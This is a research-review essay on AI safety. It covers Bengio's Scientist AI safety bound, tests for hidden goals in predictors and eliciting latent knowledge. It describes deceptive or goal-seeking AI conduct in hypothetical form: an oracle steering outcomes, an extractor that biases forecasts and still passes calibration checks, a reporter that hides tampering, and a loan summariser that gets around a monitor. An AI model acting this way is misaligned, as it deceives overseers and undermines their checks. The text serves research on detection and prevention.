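A coordinated pattern of errors is much more likely if training rewards it. The design tries to prevent such rewards through consequence-invariance, which means that the consequences of releasing the Predictor's answers must not affect the training objective, the weight updates, or the choice of which saved version to keep. The dataset is fixed before training. If people later observe what followed a forecast, they can add it to a future Predictor's data as an ordinary record.

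The rule allows questions about consequences. Training can penalise a Predictor for misjudging what a forecast would cause, but not for the effects themselves. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the real-world effects of its actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an oracle trained to maximise its future accuracy could benefit from making the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by killing everyone.

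The formal definition uses symmetries, which are relabellings of possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses is one example. For a symmetry σ, let σ*Q* be the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. A training objective *J* is consequence-invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*) for every such σ. An objective that favoured one future over its equally likely counterpart under σ would violate this equality.

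Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast of that move, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is correct. A Predictor could therefore steer the counter to +5 without ever being wrong, by forecasting 3/4 when the counter is below 5 and 1/4 when it is above. But this world stays the same when left and right are swapped, so a consequence-invariant Predictor whose forecast favors right at −3 must favor left equally strongly at +3. Steering to +5 requires favoring right at both positions, so the invariance rules it out. It doesn't rule out steering to zero, because the swap leaves zero in place.

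The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, and on whether the Predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They require the training process to be consequence-invariant too, but not the trained Predictor, whose errors may favour one side. They acknowledge that the requirement on training is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

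### The safety bound

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could pass through a dangerous Predictor by accident on its way to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with its own guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of *H* over the whole deployment by more than a tolerance, *A*_safe. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this test. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training,

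probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Multiplied by training | Dangerous now, per million | Chance that training is in this band | Product |
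|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Low | 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.7 | 140 |

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum of the products, about 142 in a million. The bound uses the worst value of each factor, so it is 4 × 50 = 200 in a million. The proof works the same way. The dangerous fraction in every band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

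The theorem doesn't use the Explainer and would hold for a Predictor that gave only direct answers, so it is not evidence that a causal bottleneck reveals hidden goals. The theorem also requires only that *C*_bad be finite. With a *C*_bad of 250,000, the bound in the illustration would be 1, which is no protection. The safety case depends on both factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

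In the Scientist AI design, the argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The example is a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with *H* as severe harm to 100 users. If harming each user takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves, the Predictor has to make 10,000 errors. If 1 Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

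A neural network's errors are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them. For example, a Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge every reply in which the chatbot flatters a user. If that error alone were enough to cause the harm, and 1 Predictor in 100 had learned it, then 1 in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also say that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions that are common within a loss band. This seems to be the weakest point in the safety argument, and it would be hard to settle by measurement. Researchers can't sample random networks and count the dangerous ones in the bands that matter, because random networks almost never have losses as low as trained ones.

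The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training has no signal that favours harm. Bengio (2025) illustrates this with Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given between the two papers. If 1 move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Go programs can be trained to win because their training rewards winning. Training the Scientist AI would reward only closeness to the posterior, so it would favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with accuracy or with something else that training responds to.

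Such a correlation is possible, because a Predictor that forecasts human behaviour well has to represent how people plan and deceive, and nobody has shown that these representations could never steer its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether gradients or other quantities available to training can identify the dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses.

The main parts of the case have different standing:

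| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model of the world |
| The bound follows from its premises | Proved |
| *R*_shell and *C*_bad are small | Argued, not proved |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior as computation grows | Assumed |
| Statements keep their ordinary meanings | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | Assumed, or checked for each deployment |

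The last assumption is necessary because small risks can add up. If each of 20 forecasts adds 0.1 to the log-odds of *H*, all of them pass a guardrail with α = 0.5, but together they raise the probability of *H* from 0.02 to about 0.13. For readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result, which is that with enough computation, the Predictor's guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. This result needs the last three assumptions in the table but gives no protection during training.

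### Concessions and objections

Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could hold beliefs that no statement can express, which the Explainer couldn't report. They claim to have only partly addressed eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned. In his talk, Bengio described a guarantee that the system's confident answers would be true in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The guarantee is one-sided because the system might still withhold something it could deduce.

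He also said that he couldn't completely rule out drift in the meanings of the Explainer's variables. According to the 2026 paper, training would discourage this drift. For example, a variable called "gate fault" has to fit sensor readings, paraphrases, translations and many people's claims. If it also stood for something else, it would usually explain this evidence less well.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the old objection that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask the oracle which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then take that action. Bengio plans to build an agent this way. He would train one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, so that developers could stop the network from favouring actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. The 2026 safety bound doesn't cover such agents.

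Wiblin also doubted that a system could learn what a fact is from mathematics and computer programs and then apply the idea to psychology or geopolitics. Bengio replied that a failure would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that the guardrail would then be cautious. That failure would be safe, but a system could also misread a question and answer it confidently. The design rules this out only by assuming that statements keep their ordinary meanings.

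Another difficulty is that data from passive observation often fit several causal models whose arrows point in different directions, and the Scientist AI would not run its own experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this and say that the system would average over theories that fit the past equally well. It could also learn from records of other people's experiments. Still, an explanation might show an auditor an arrow whose direction the evidence does not settle.

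### Plans for testing

The 2026 paper is a specification and reports no experiments. It lists what the process for separating facts from claims has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero has begun building the system and is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further, with the new objective and data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply, because they assume that training starts from random weights. In preliminary work, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried did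 worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This will make it harder to tell whether the new objective itself reduces ability.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the Explainer's statements keep their meaning when paraphrased or translated, and whether the system distinguishes "the gate is faulty" from "someone said the gate is faulty". Those tests would give evidence about whether the names in an explanation can be trusted. Testing the bottleneck itself would require changing a statement's probability, as with the gate fault in the dam model, and measuring how much the final forecast changes.

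## Can a reader tell a goal from an ordinary forecast?

Even if a causal bottleneck works as intended, finding the contract's status in the dam model doesn't show that the predictor has a hidden goal. If gate faults really are more common in renewal years, an accurate model needs an arrow from the contract to the gate fault. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't distinguish a hidden goal from an ordinary forecast, because any system that makes good decisions about the dam has to track the same causes, whatever its goal.

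Four hypothetical predictors each estimate the chance of a breach this year if nobody repairs the dam. It is a renewal year, and the inspection logs support a fault probability of 0.15. All four write models with the same variables and arrows. The first predictor is accurate, so it puts the fault probability at 0.15 and forecasts a breach probability of 0.0658. The second is mistaken, the third favours repairs, and the fourth favours the contractor's income. These three all put the fault probability at about 0.37 and forecast a breach probability of 0.12, so the operator orders repairs.

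An engineer who inspected the gate might discover that 0.37 is too high. But the three inaccurate models are identical, so nothing in them shows which predictor simply made a mistake. The predictors behave differently only if the consequences of a high forecast change and they learn about the change (the numbers are invented):

| What follows a forecast of 0.10 or more | Accurate | Mistaken | Favours repairs | Favours the contractor |
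|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor repairs the dam for a fee | 0.0658 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The operator's own engineers repair the dam | 0.0658 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0658 |
| Nobody repairs the dam | 0.0658 | 0.12 | 0.0658 | 0.0658 |

If the predictors were asked for the overall chance of a breach, an honest answer would depend partly on the operator's plans, because repairs make a breach less likely. Asking instead for the chance of a breach without repairs avoids this problem, because that chance stays the same whatever the operator does with the forecast.

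An analyst caught the opaque predictor earlier by changing the contract's status in the input. Here, even the accurate forecast depends on that status, since it would be 0.0532 in an ordinary year. The analyst therefore has to change what the forecast leads to without changing the evidence about the dam.

### Mechanisms, decisions and utilities

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this kind of test. A system counts as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

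Their method pairs every variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. In the dam model, the mechanism of the breach is the list of four breach probabilities. The mechanism of a decision is the rule for making it. Experimenters can change one mechanism and see whether others change in response.

The paper's smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), and this affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

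D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ice sets the mechanism of X, and the placing of the cheese sets the mechanism of U. Experimenters change one of these at a time and repeat the game until the mouse has learned about the change:

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Choice |
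|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

The mouse's rule for choosing depends on the ice and on where the cheese is. The graph of mechanisms therefore has arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. These arrows point in the opposite direction to those in the ordinary graph, because the mouse chooses with later outcomes in mind.

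To find out what the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenters cut links in the ordinary graph. If they make the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. They can't show in a similar way that the cheese is a means to something else, because nothing comes after U in the graph. If they make the mouse's position independent of its choice, however, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is placed, because its choice no longer makes any difference.

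Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenters remove W's effects on the variables directly after it.
- The response disappears after they remove V's effects on the variables directly after it.

If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, then V is a decision and W is a utility. In the example, D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither.

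Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under demanding assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change and must not switch between equally good options without a reason. The experimenters must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

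### What the procedure finds in a predictor

The dam table is an informal version of this test for the graph forecast → repairs → payment. Having the operator's engineers do the repairs cuts the link from repairs to payment. The predictor that favours the contractor then stops exaggerating, but the one that favours repairs stops only when nobody acts on its forecast.

A predictor with no goal besides accuracy can also count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Training penalises the squared error of the critic's predictions, and the procedure labels the critic's prediction as a decision and its accuracy as the utility. For a predictor trained on accuracy, a reader therefore needs to check whether the procedure labels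 anything besides accuracy as a utility.

A reader can't tell a goal from a forecast by looking at an ordinary causal graph. Kenton and colleagues show this with a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Everitt and colleagues had earlier concluded from the graph that the system had no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the user model came from. If developers trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the predicted clicks, and the recommender's policy would adapt. The ordinary graph is the same whether or not the model was trained this way, and only the graph of mechanisms shows the difference.

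Explicit causal models usually have no mechanism variables. The dam model describes how rain and gate faults cause breaches, but it cannot represent an arrow from the rule about who receives the repair fee to the rule the predictor uses to set its numbers. It also leaves out the forecast, the repairs and the payment. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the experimenters include. If the graph contained repairs but not payments, the procedure would label repairs as the utility of a predictor that favours the contractor.

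A trained network also needs some way to learn that the consequences have changed. Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. In their terms, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same is generally true of a network whose weights no longer change.

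Experimenters can describe the new consequences to a language model in its prompt, but they may have to retrain other kinds of network. Retraining would reveal little about the Scientist AI, because its design requires training that ignores the consequences of releasing forecasts. To look for a goal that such a network might have picked up by accident, experimenters would have to tell the trained network about the new consequences.

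### Finding an agent's traces in existing data

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, look for agents in existing data. Their structural final model joins two copies of the same causal system, one representing what would have happened without the agent and the other representing what researchers observe. In what they call an intentional intervention, the agent sets a variable in the observed copy according to the value that one of that variable's effects would have had in the copy without the agent.

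In Compagno and Zennaro's main example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, but neither affects the other. The causal graph therefore implies that the heater's state is independent of the weather. Someone who turns on the heater when the room would otherwise be cold makes the heater's state depend on the weather. Compagno and Zennaro treat a dependence that the graph rules out as a sign that an agent has intervened.

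In a simulation with 10,000 samples, a standard statistical test found no dependence between heater and weather when there was no agent. The same test found a dependence after an agent was added that turned the heater on whenever the room would otherwise have been cold and off in all other cases. This rule is odd because it switches the heater off on cold days when it would have been on anyway, so the heater runs on about half of the cold days and none of the warm ones. The oddity doesn't affect detection, which requires the rule to be deterministic but not sensible.

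The method needs a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes, since an unexpected dependence could also mean that the graph lacks an arrow. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the graph and that background conditions barely change while it acts. Their proof covers agents that set one of the direct causes of a shared effect, such as the heater in the example. The method would miss an agent that set the heater at random, or exactly as it would have been anyway, because this would leave no forbidden dependence.

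In the dam example, the contractor's payment could depend on both the forecast and the contract's status. If the contract has no other connection to the forecast, a dependence between them is suspicious, and the method would flag the opaque predictor that raised its forecast in renewal years. But if the contract affects the gate, as it does for the four predictors above, even an accurate forecast depends on the contract. The dependence then doesn't show that a predictor has a goal, and the investigator has to check whether the forecast changed more than the contract's effect on the gate justifies.

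Compagno and Zennaro use experiments to discover an agent's goal. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, so watching people smoke doesn't show which effect they smoke for. In their simulation, removing the damage left the rate of smoking unchanged, while removing the pleasure changed it. Their equations imply a fall from about 60 percent to zero. The second row of the dam table uses the same method, removing the contractor's fee and keeping the repairs.

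In both simulations, Compagno and Zennaro wrote the agents' rules themselves and used systems with three variables. The simulations show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they give no evidence about trained predictors.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows how well one formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit equally well. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Experimenters could rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for another kind, but they could always divide the remaining ones further. In the dam example, the predictor's goal might be the contractor's income, the contractor's survival as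 a company, or a bonus for one of its managers.

They also object that the usual formal models assume a single agent in a passive environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to work out their strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A published forecast raises a similar problem because its readers also have goals and expectations.

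Looking inside the system may not help. The same goal can have many different implementations, and part of the goal can lie outside the system. A mouse that only looks for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. To test whether goals are recognisable inside a network, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

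This experiment is weak evidence about hidden goals. Its networks only sorted points into classes, and the classifiers were given the networks' weights instead of their activity while running. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure, although both linear and nonlinear classifiers failed.

The argument about fine distinctions is stronger, but it is a bigger problem for a theory of goals than for a safety test. An investigator looking for a hidden goal only needs to tell apart descriptions that predict different outputs in situations that matter. If a predictor responds to the contractor's fee, the operator can stop relying on it without knowing whether the company or its manager ultimately benefits. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They suggest watching how systems behave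 in realistic simulations under varying constraints, but concede that the simulations may not match how people use AI in the future.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this criticism and combines tests of behaviour with measurements inside the network. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text versions of small mazes to a goal square. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Most of the key collecting therefore depended on the key being useful, but some of it didn't.

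Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the model's position and the location of the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from unexpected goals, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible on the model's map. But the researchers had assigned the goal, so they knew what to look for, unlike someone searching for a hidden goal.

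### From mechanisms to intentions

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a forum post about interpretability, distinguishes algorithmic descriptions, which explain how a network computes its outputs, from intentional descriptions, which attribute beliefs and aims to it. Strategic deception has to be described in intentional terms, because it depends on the system's beliefs about what other people think and how they will react. Interpretability research mostly produces algorithmic descriptions, and nobody has worked out in general how to derive one kind of description from the other.

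An intentional state, such as a goal, is easiest to link to a model's internals when it corresponds to a single internal variable. For example, researchers have found a direction in some language models' activity that reliably triggers refusals. But several redundant mechanisms may produce the same state, or the state may exist only in the operation of the whole system. A chess program that searches through possible continuations may rank one move above another, although no single part of the program contains that ranking.

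A causal bottleneck solves part of this problem by giving facts about the dam their own variables, but it gives none to goals. For the predictor that favours the contractor, the goal shows up only in how the predicted probability of a fault changes with the fee.

One commenter on the post proposed a more limited detector that would catch a system representing one thing as true and reporting another. In the dam example, it would catch an extractor that internally estimates a fault probability of 0.15 but writes 0.37. One of the post's writers replied that simple facts, such as the capital of France, may be easy to locate in a network, but that beliefs such as whether a safeguard is adequate might not be. A system could also tell people what they want to hear without tracking whether it is true.

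Another commenter argued that partial solutions could be very useful in practice. The same writer conceded that the post was perhaps overconfident, and that a classifier trained to spot one kind of bad behaviour might not require a general solution. This seems right for the dam, where the operator needs a warning about biased forecasts more than a theory of intention.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why even the examples needed to test a detector are hard to label. It distinguishes deception that works by changing someone's beliefs from a conditioned response that looks similar. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to time in the garden, without considering what its owner will believe. One clue to which kind of behaviour this is would be whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

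One of their AI examples resembles the dam. Developers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get around the monitor or have acquired a habit of harsher language. The summaries don't show which explanation is right, so Smith and colleagues recommend testing the model in closely related scenarios to see how its behaviour changes. They also warn that the model's beliefs and goals may be underdetermined, meaning several accounts would fit everything it does.

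Training could also have led the predictor with a fault probability of 0.37 to link renewal years to high fault probabilities. It would then give 0.12 in every row of the dam table, like the mistaken predictor, and its forecasts would still favour the contractor as long as the usual arrangement lasted.

### What access does the reader need?

Someone who can read only the causal model can find variables that look out of place and compare the numbers to outside evidence. Those checks are enough to reject a forecast based on a fault probability of 0.37, but they don't show why the number is wrong.

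Letting a reader edit the finished model does little to help them tell a hidden goal from a mistake. Changing the fault probability from 0.37 to 0.15 lowers the forecast from 0.12 to 0.0658 in either case. The edit tests the executor's arithmetic, but a hidden goal would affect the process that chose 0.37.

The reader therefore must be able to re-run the extractor with the same evidence about the dam but different consequences. Arghal and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who showed in 2016 that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. Amin and Singh assume that the agent sees everything relevant and maximises its utility perfectly in every new environment, and that the observer can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues don't expect these assumptions to hold for agents built on language models.

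A more realistic experiment would need controls. Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, which makes the results harder to interpret. If told that the operator's engineers will do the repairs, the predictor might infer that they have already examined the gate and therefore lower the fault probability. The reader could check this by keeping the engineers in the prompt and changing only whether the contractor receives a fee. If training has made the behaviour a habit, the reader would also need to retrain the predictor with different rewards or data.

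The system might also recognise the test and behave differently. The deception detector post suggests that re-running an interaction may be much easier than reading intentions from a network's mechanisms, but is probably less relevant in the most critical cases.

An explicit causal model makes these experiments more informative by showing which estimate changed. If the predictor were opaque, the reader would see only that the forecast fell from 0.12 to 0.0658 when the contractor's fee disappeared. The explicit model would also show that the fault probability fell from 0.37 to 0.15 while the other numbers stayed the same, so the reader would know to have someone inspect the gate.

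## Can the goal sit in the part that writes the model?

An extractor could favour the contractor without adding anything suspicious to the model. Suppose the contract has no effect on the gate, so the probability of a gate fault is 0.1 every year. The extractor writes 0.1 in ordinary years, but in renewal years, when C is true, it writes 0.3. The executor does its usual arithmetic, and the forecast is

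0.7 × 0.028 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.1036

instead of 0.0532. This is above 0.10, so the operator orders repairs. The published model has the same variables, arrows and rule for a breach as before. Only the fault probability has changed, and an honest extractor would also change it from year to year as new evidence came in.

The data-processing inequality still holds. The information about the contract went through the model, as the safety argument requires, but it was labeled as information about the gate.

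### Checking the number

An analyst could compare the extractor's numbers with records of past faults. The analyst wouldn't need to think of the contract, because they could group the years by the number the extractor wrote. If the gate was faulty in only a tenth of the years marked 0.3, that number is too high.

One dam provides too little data to tell whether the true chance of a fault in a renewal year is 0.1 or 0.3. It would have about five renewal years in 20 years, and the probability that all five pass without a fault is 0.59 if the true chance is 0.1 and 0.17 if it is 0.3. With 50 renewal years from similar dams, the analyst should find about 5 faults in the first case and 15 in the second. Treating 10 or more faults as support for 0.3, and fewer as support for 0.1, would then give the wrong answer less than 5 percent of the time.

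A biased extractor can also pass this check. Suppose it writes 0.3 both in renewal years and in an equal number of ordinary years when the real chance of a fault is 0.5. The gate is then faulty in 30 percent of the years marked 0.3. The contractor loses nothing, because in those ordinary years the operator orders repairs whether the forecast is 0.1036 or the honest 0.154. To find the bias, the analyst would have to separate the renewal years from the others.

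Sometimes there are no reliable records. If only the contractor opens the gate, it can report faults it didn't find. Nobody records the private doubts of a bank's customers before a run, and a new kind of event has no past cases.

The analyst could instead run the extractor twice on the same inspection logs, changing only the contract's status. The fault probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which nothing in the logs could justify. But this test requires access to the extractor, and the analyst has to think of varying the contract's status even though it isn't in the model's list of variables.

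A cruder version of this test avoids the search. The analyst removes everything except the gate's own records and checks whether the fault probability changes. Any change needs an explanation, but this test will raise many false alarms because letters and invoices can contain real evidence about the gate.

### The SmartVault

These checks test for dishonesty after training, but developers would prefer to train an honest extractor from the start. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond.

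A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, so people would like to use that representation to check whether the diamond is really there.

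The developers therefore add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, including clumsy tampering that is obvious on video, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge. The reporter acts as an extractor, since it takes a trained network and supplies values for variables that people understand.

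Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and reports that.

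People judge all the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people made any mistakes, the human simulator would have the lower loss because it would copy those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then reports the tampering, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

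In the main version of this example, the predictor already uses a network of variables and arrows, but not the same ones people use. So giving the predictor a causal model doesn't solve the problem, because the extractor still has to translate that model into people's terms.

The dam could have the same problem if the contractor also wrote the inspection reports and exaggerated every sign of wear in renewal years. An engineer who read an exaggerated report would put the probability of a fault at 0.3. The network also has the gate's motor currents, which the engineer can't interpret, and its internal estimate would stay at 0.1.

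| Inspection report | Network's internal estimate | Direct translator writes | Human simulator writes | Forecast using the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0532 |
| Exaggerated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1036 |

If the developers train only on years with accurate reports, they can't tell the two extractors apart. The human simulator then produces the same forecasts as the biased extractor above, although nothing in the network is trying to enrich the contractor. This still counts as a hidden goal, because the definition doesn't require intention.

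### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that works however the network works internally. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would.

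The builder might start by taking labels from someone who knows more than the observers. In the vault, a person could operate the machinery, try to fool the observers, and then record what really happened. At the dam, engineers could write exaggerated reports and label them with the gate's true condition. An extractor that copied an ordinary reader would get these cases wrong.

The breaker replies that training might produce an extractor that copies a reader careful enough to check for every trick an engineer could think of. That extractor would get all the new cases right but miss a trick that depends on physics no engineer understands.

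The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. But training a network may take far fewer resources to discover things than any process that people can follow, in which case the assistants would need far more resources than the predictor. People could also adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might have no variable for the diamond.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

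*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which are causal models with some variables marked as decisions and others as utilities. Arrows into a decision come from the variables the decision-maker observes, and all other variables are latent to them.

The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a weather station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the station doesn't measure it directly, so sunshine is latent for both the reporter and its developers.

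The theorem relies on these definitions:

- An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift in the environment, such as a broken instrument. It is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under each of them.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own causal model, given what the agent observes. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules them, can be honest and still wrong.
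- A training strategy consists of an objective, a way of sampling data from the available conditions, and a learning algorithm. The objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe.
- A strategy is indifferent between two agents if it could produce either of them, for all the developers know.
- An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. It is a human simulator in which the evaluator needn't be human.

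Suppose a training strategy rewards agents for agreeing with an evaluator who makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under other conditions. If the strategy does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The weather reporter shows how the proof works (the numbers are invented). The sun shines on 40 percent of days. The thermometer reads "warm" on 90 percent of sunny days and 20 percent of other days, and the other measurements don't help. After a warm reading, the probability of sunshine is

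0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75,

and after a cold reading it is about 0.08. A meteorologist sees the same report and marks "sunny" as correct after a warm reading and "not sunny" after a cold one. In the proof, an evaluator makes no mistakes if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict always matches its best guess about the truth. The meteorologist meets this condition, despite being wrong about the sun on a quarter of warm days.

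The reporter's goal could be to give the most probable answer or to agree with the meteorologist. During training, the same policy is optimal for both goals.

After training, the thermometer jams at "warm". The reporter learns about this but the meteorologist doesn't. A warm reading is no longer evidence of sunshine, so the probability of sunshine returns to 0.4 and the honest answer is "not sunny". The meteorologist would still say "sunny", and so would a reporter with the second goal. That reporter was optimal throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.

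Friedl and colleagues also prove the stronger result that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the thermometer had jammed during training and the meteorologist had kept trusting it, only the answer "sunny" would have earned a reward. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because an evaluator who misjudges one day in ten at random is still usually right. At the dam, if the training data include exaggerated reports that fooled the engineers who labelled them, a capable extractor will reproduce the engineers' errors.

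The first theorem's proof depends on a lemma about goals in general, which also covers the extractor that adds 0.2 in renewal years. Suppose the developers train only on gates that someone has dismantled, so every label is right. Then an extractor that adds 0.2 only when nobody will dismantle the gate scores as well as an honest one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a training strategy can't guarantee honesty if it rewards only behaviour and has no other way of choosing between equally capable agents. But it doesn't give the probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. Its conclusion is also close to its premise, because a strategy that could produce any capable agent could produce a bad one if one exists. The proof shows that a bad one always exists when the evaluator can be fooled somewhere outside training.

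Real training methods favour some networks over others with the same score. The theorem still applies to them, because indifference is defined in terms of what the developers know, unless the developers can show which extractor their method favours. It also wouldn't apply if they trained with correct labels on every kind of situation in which the evaluator would otherwise be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the network's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work.

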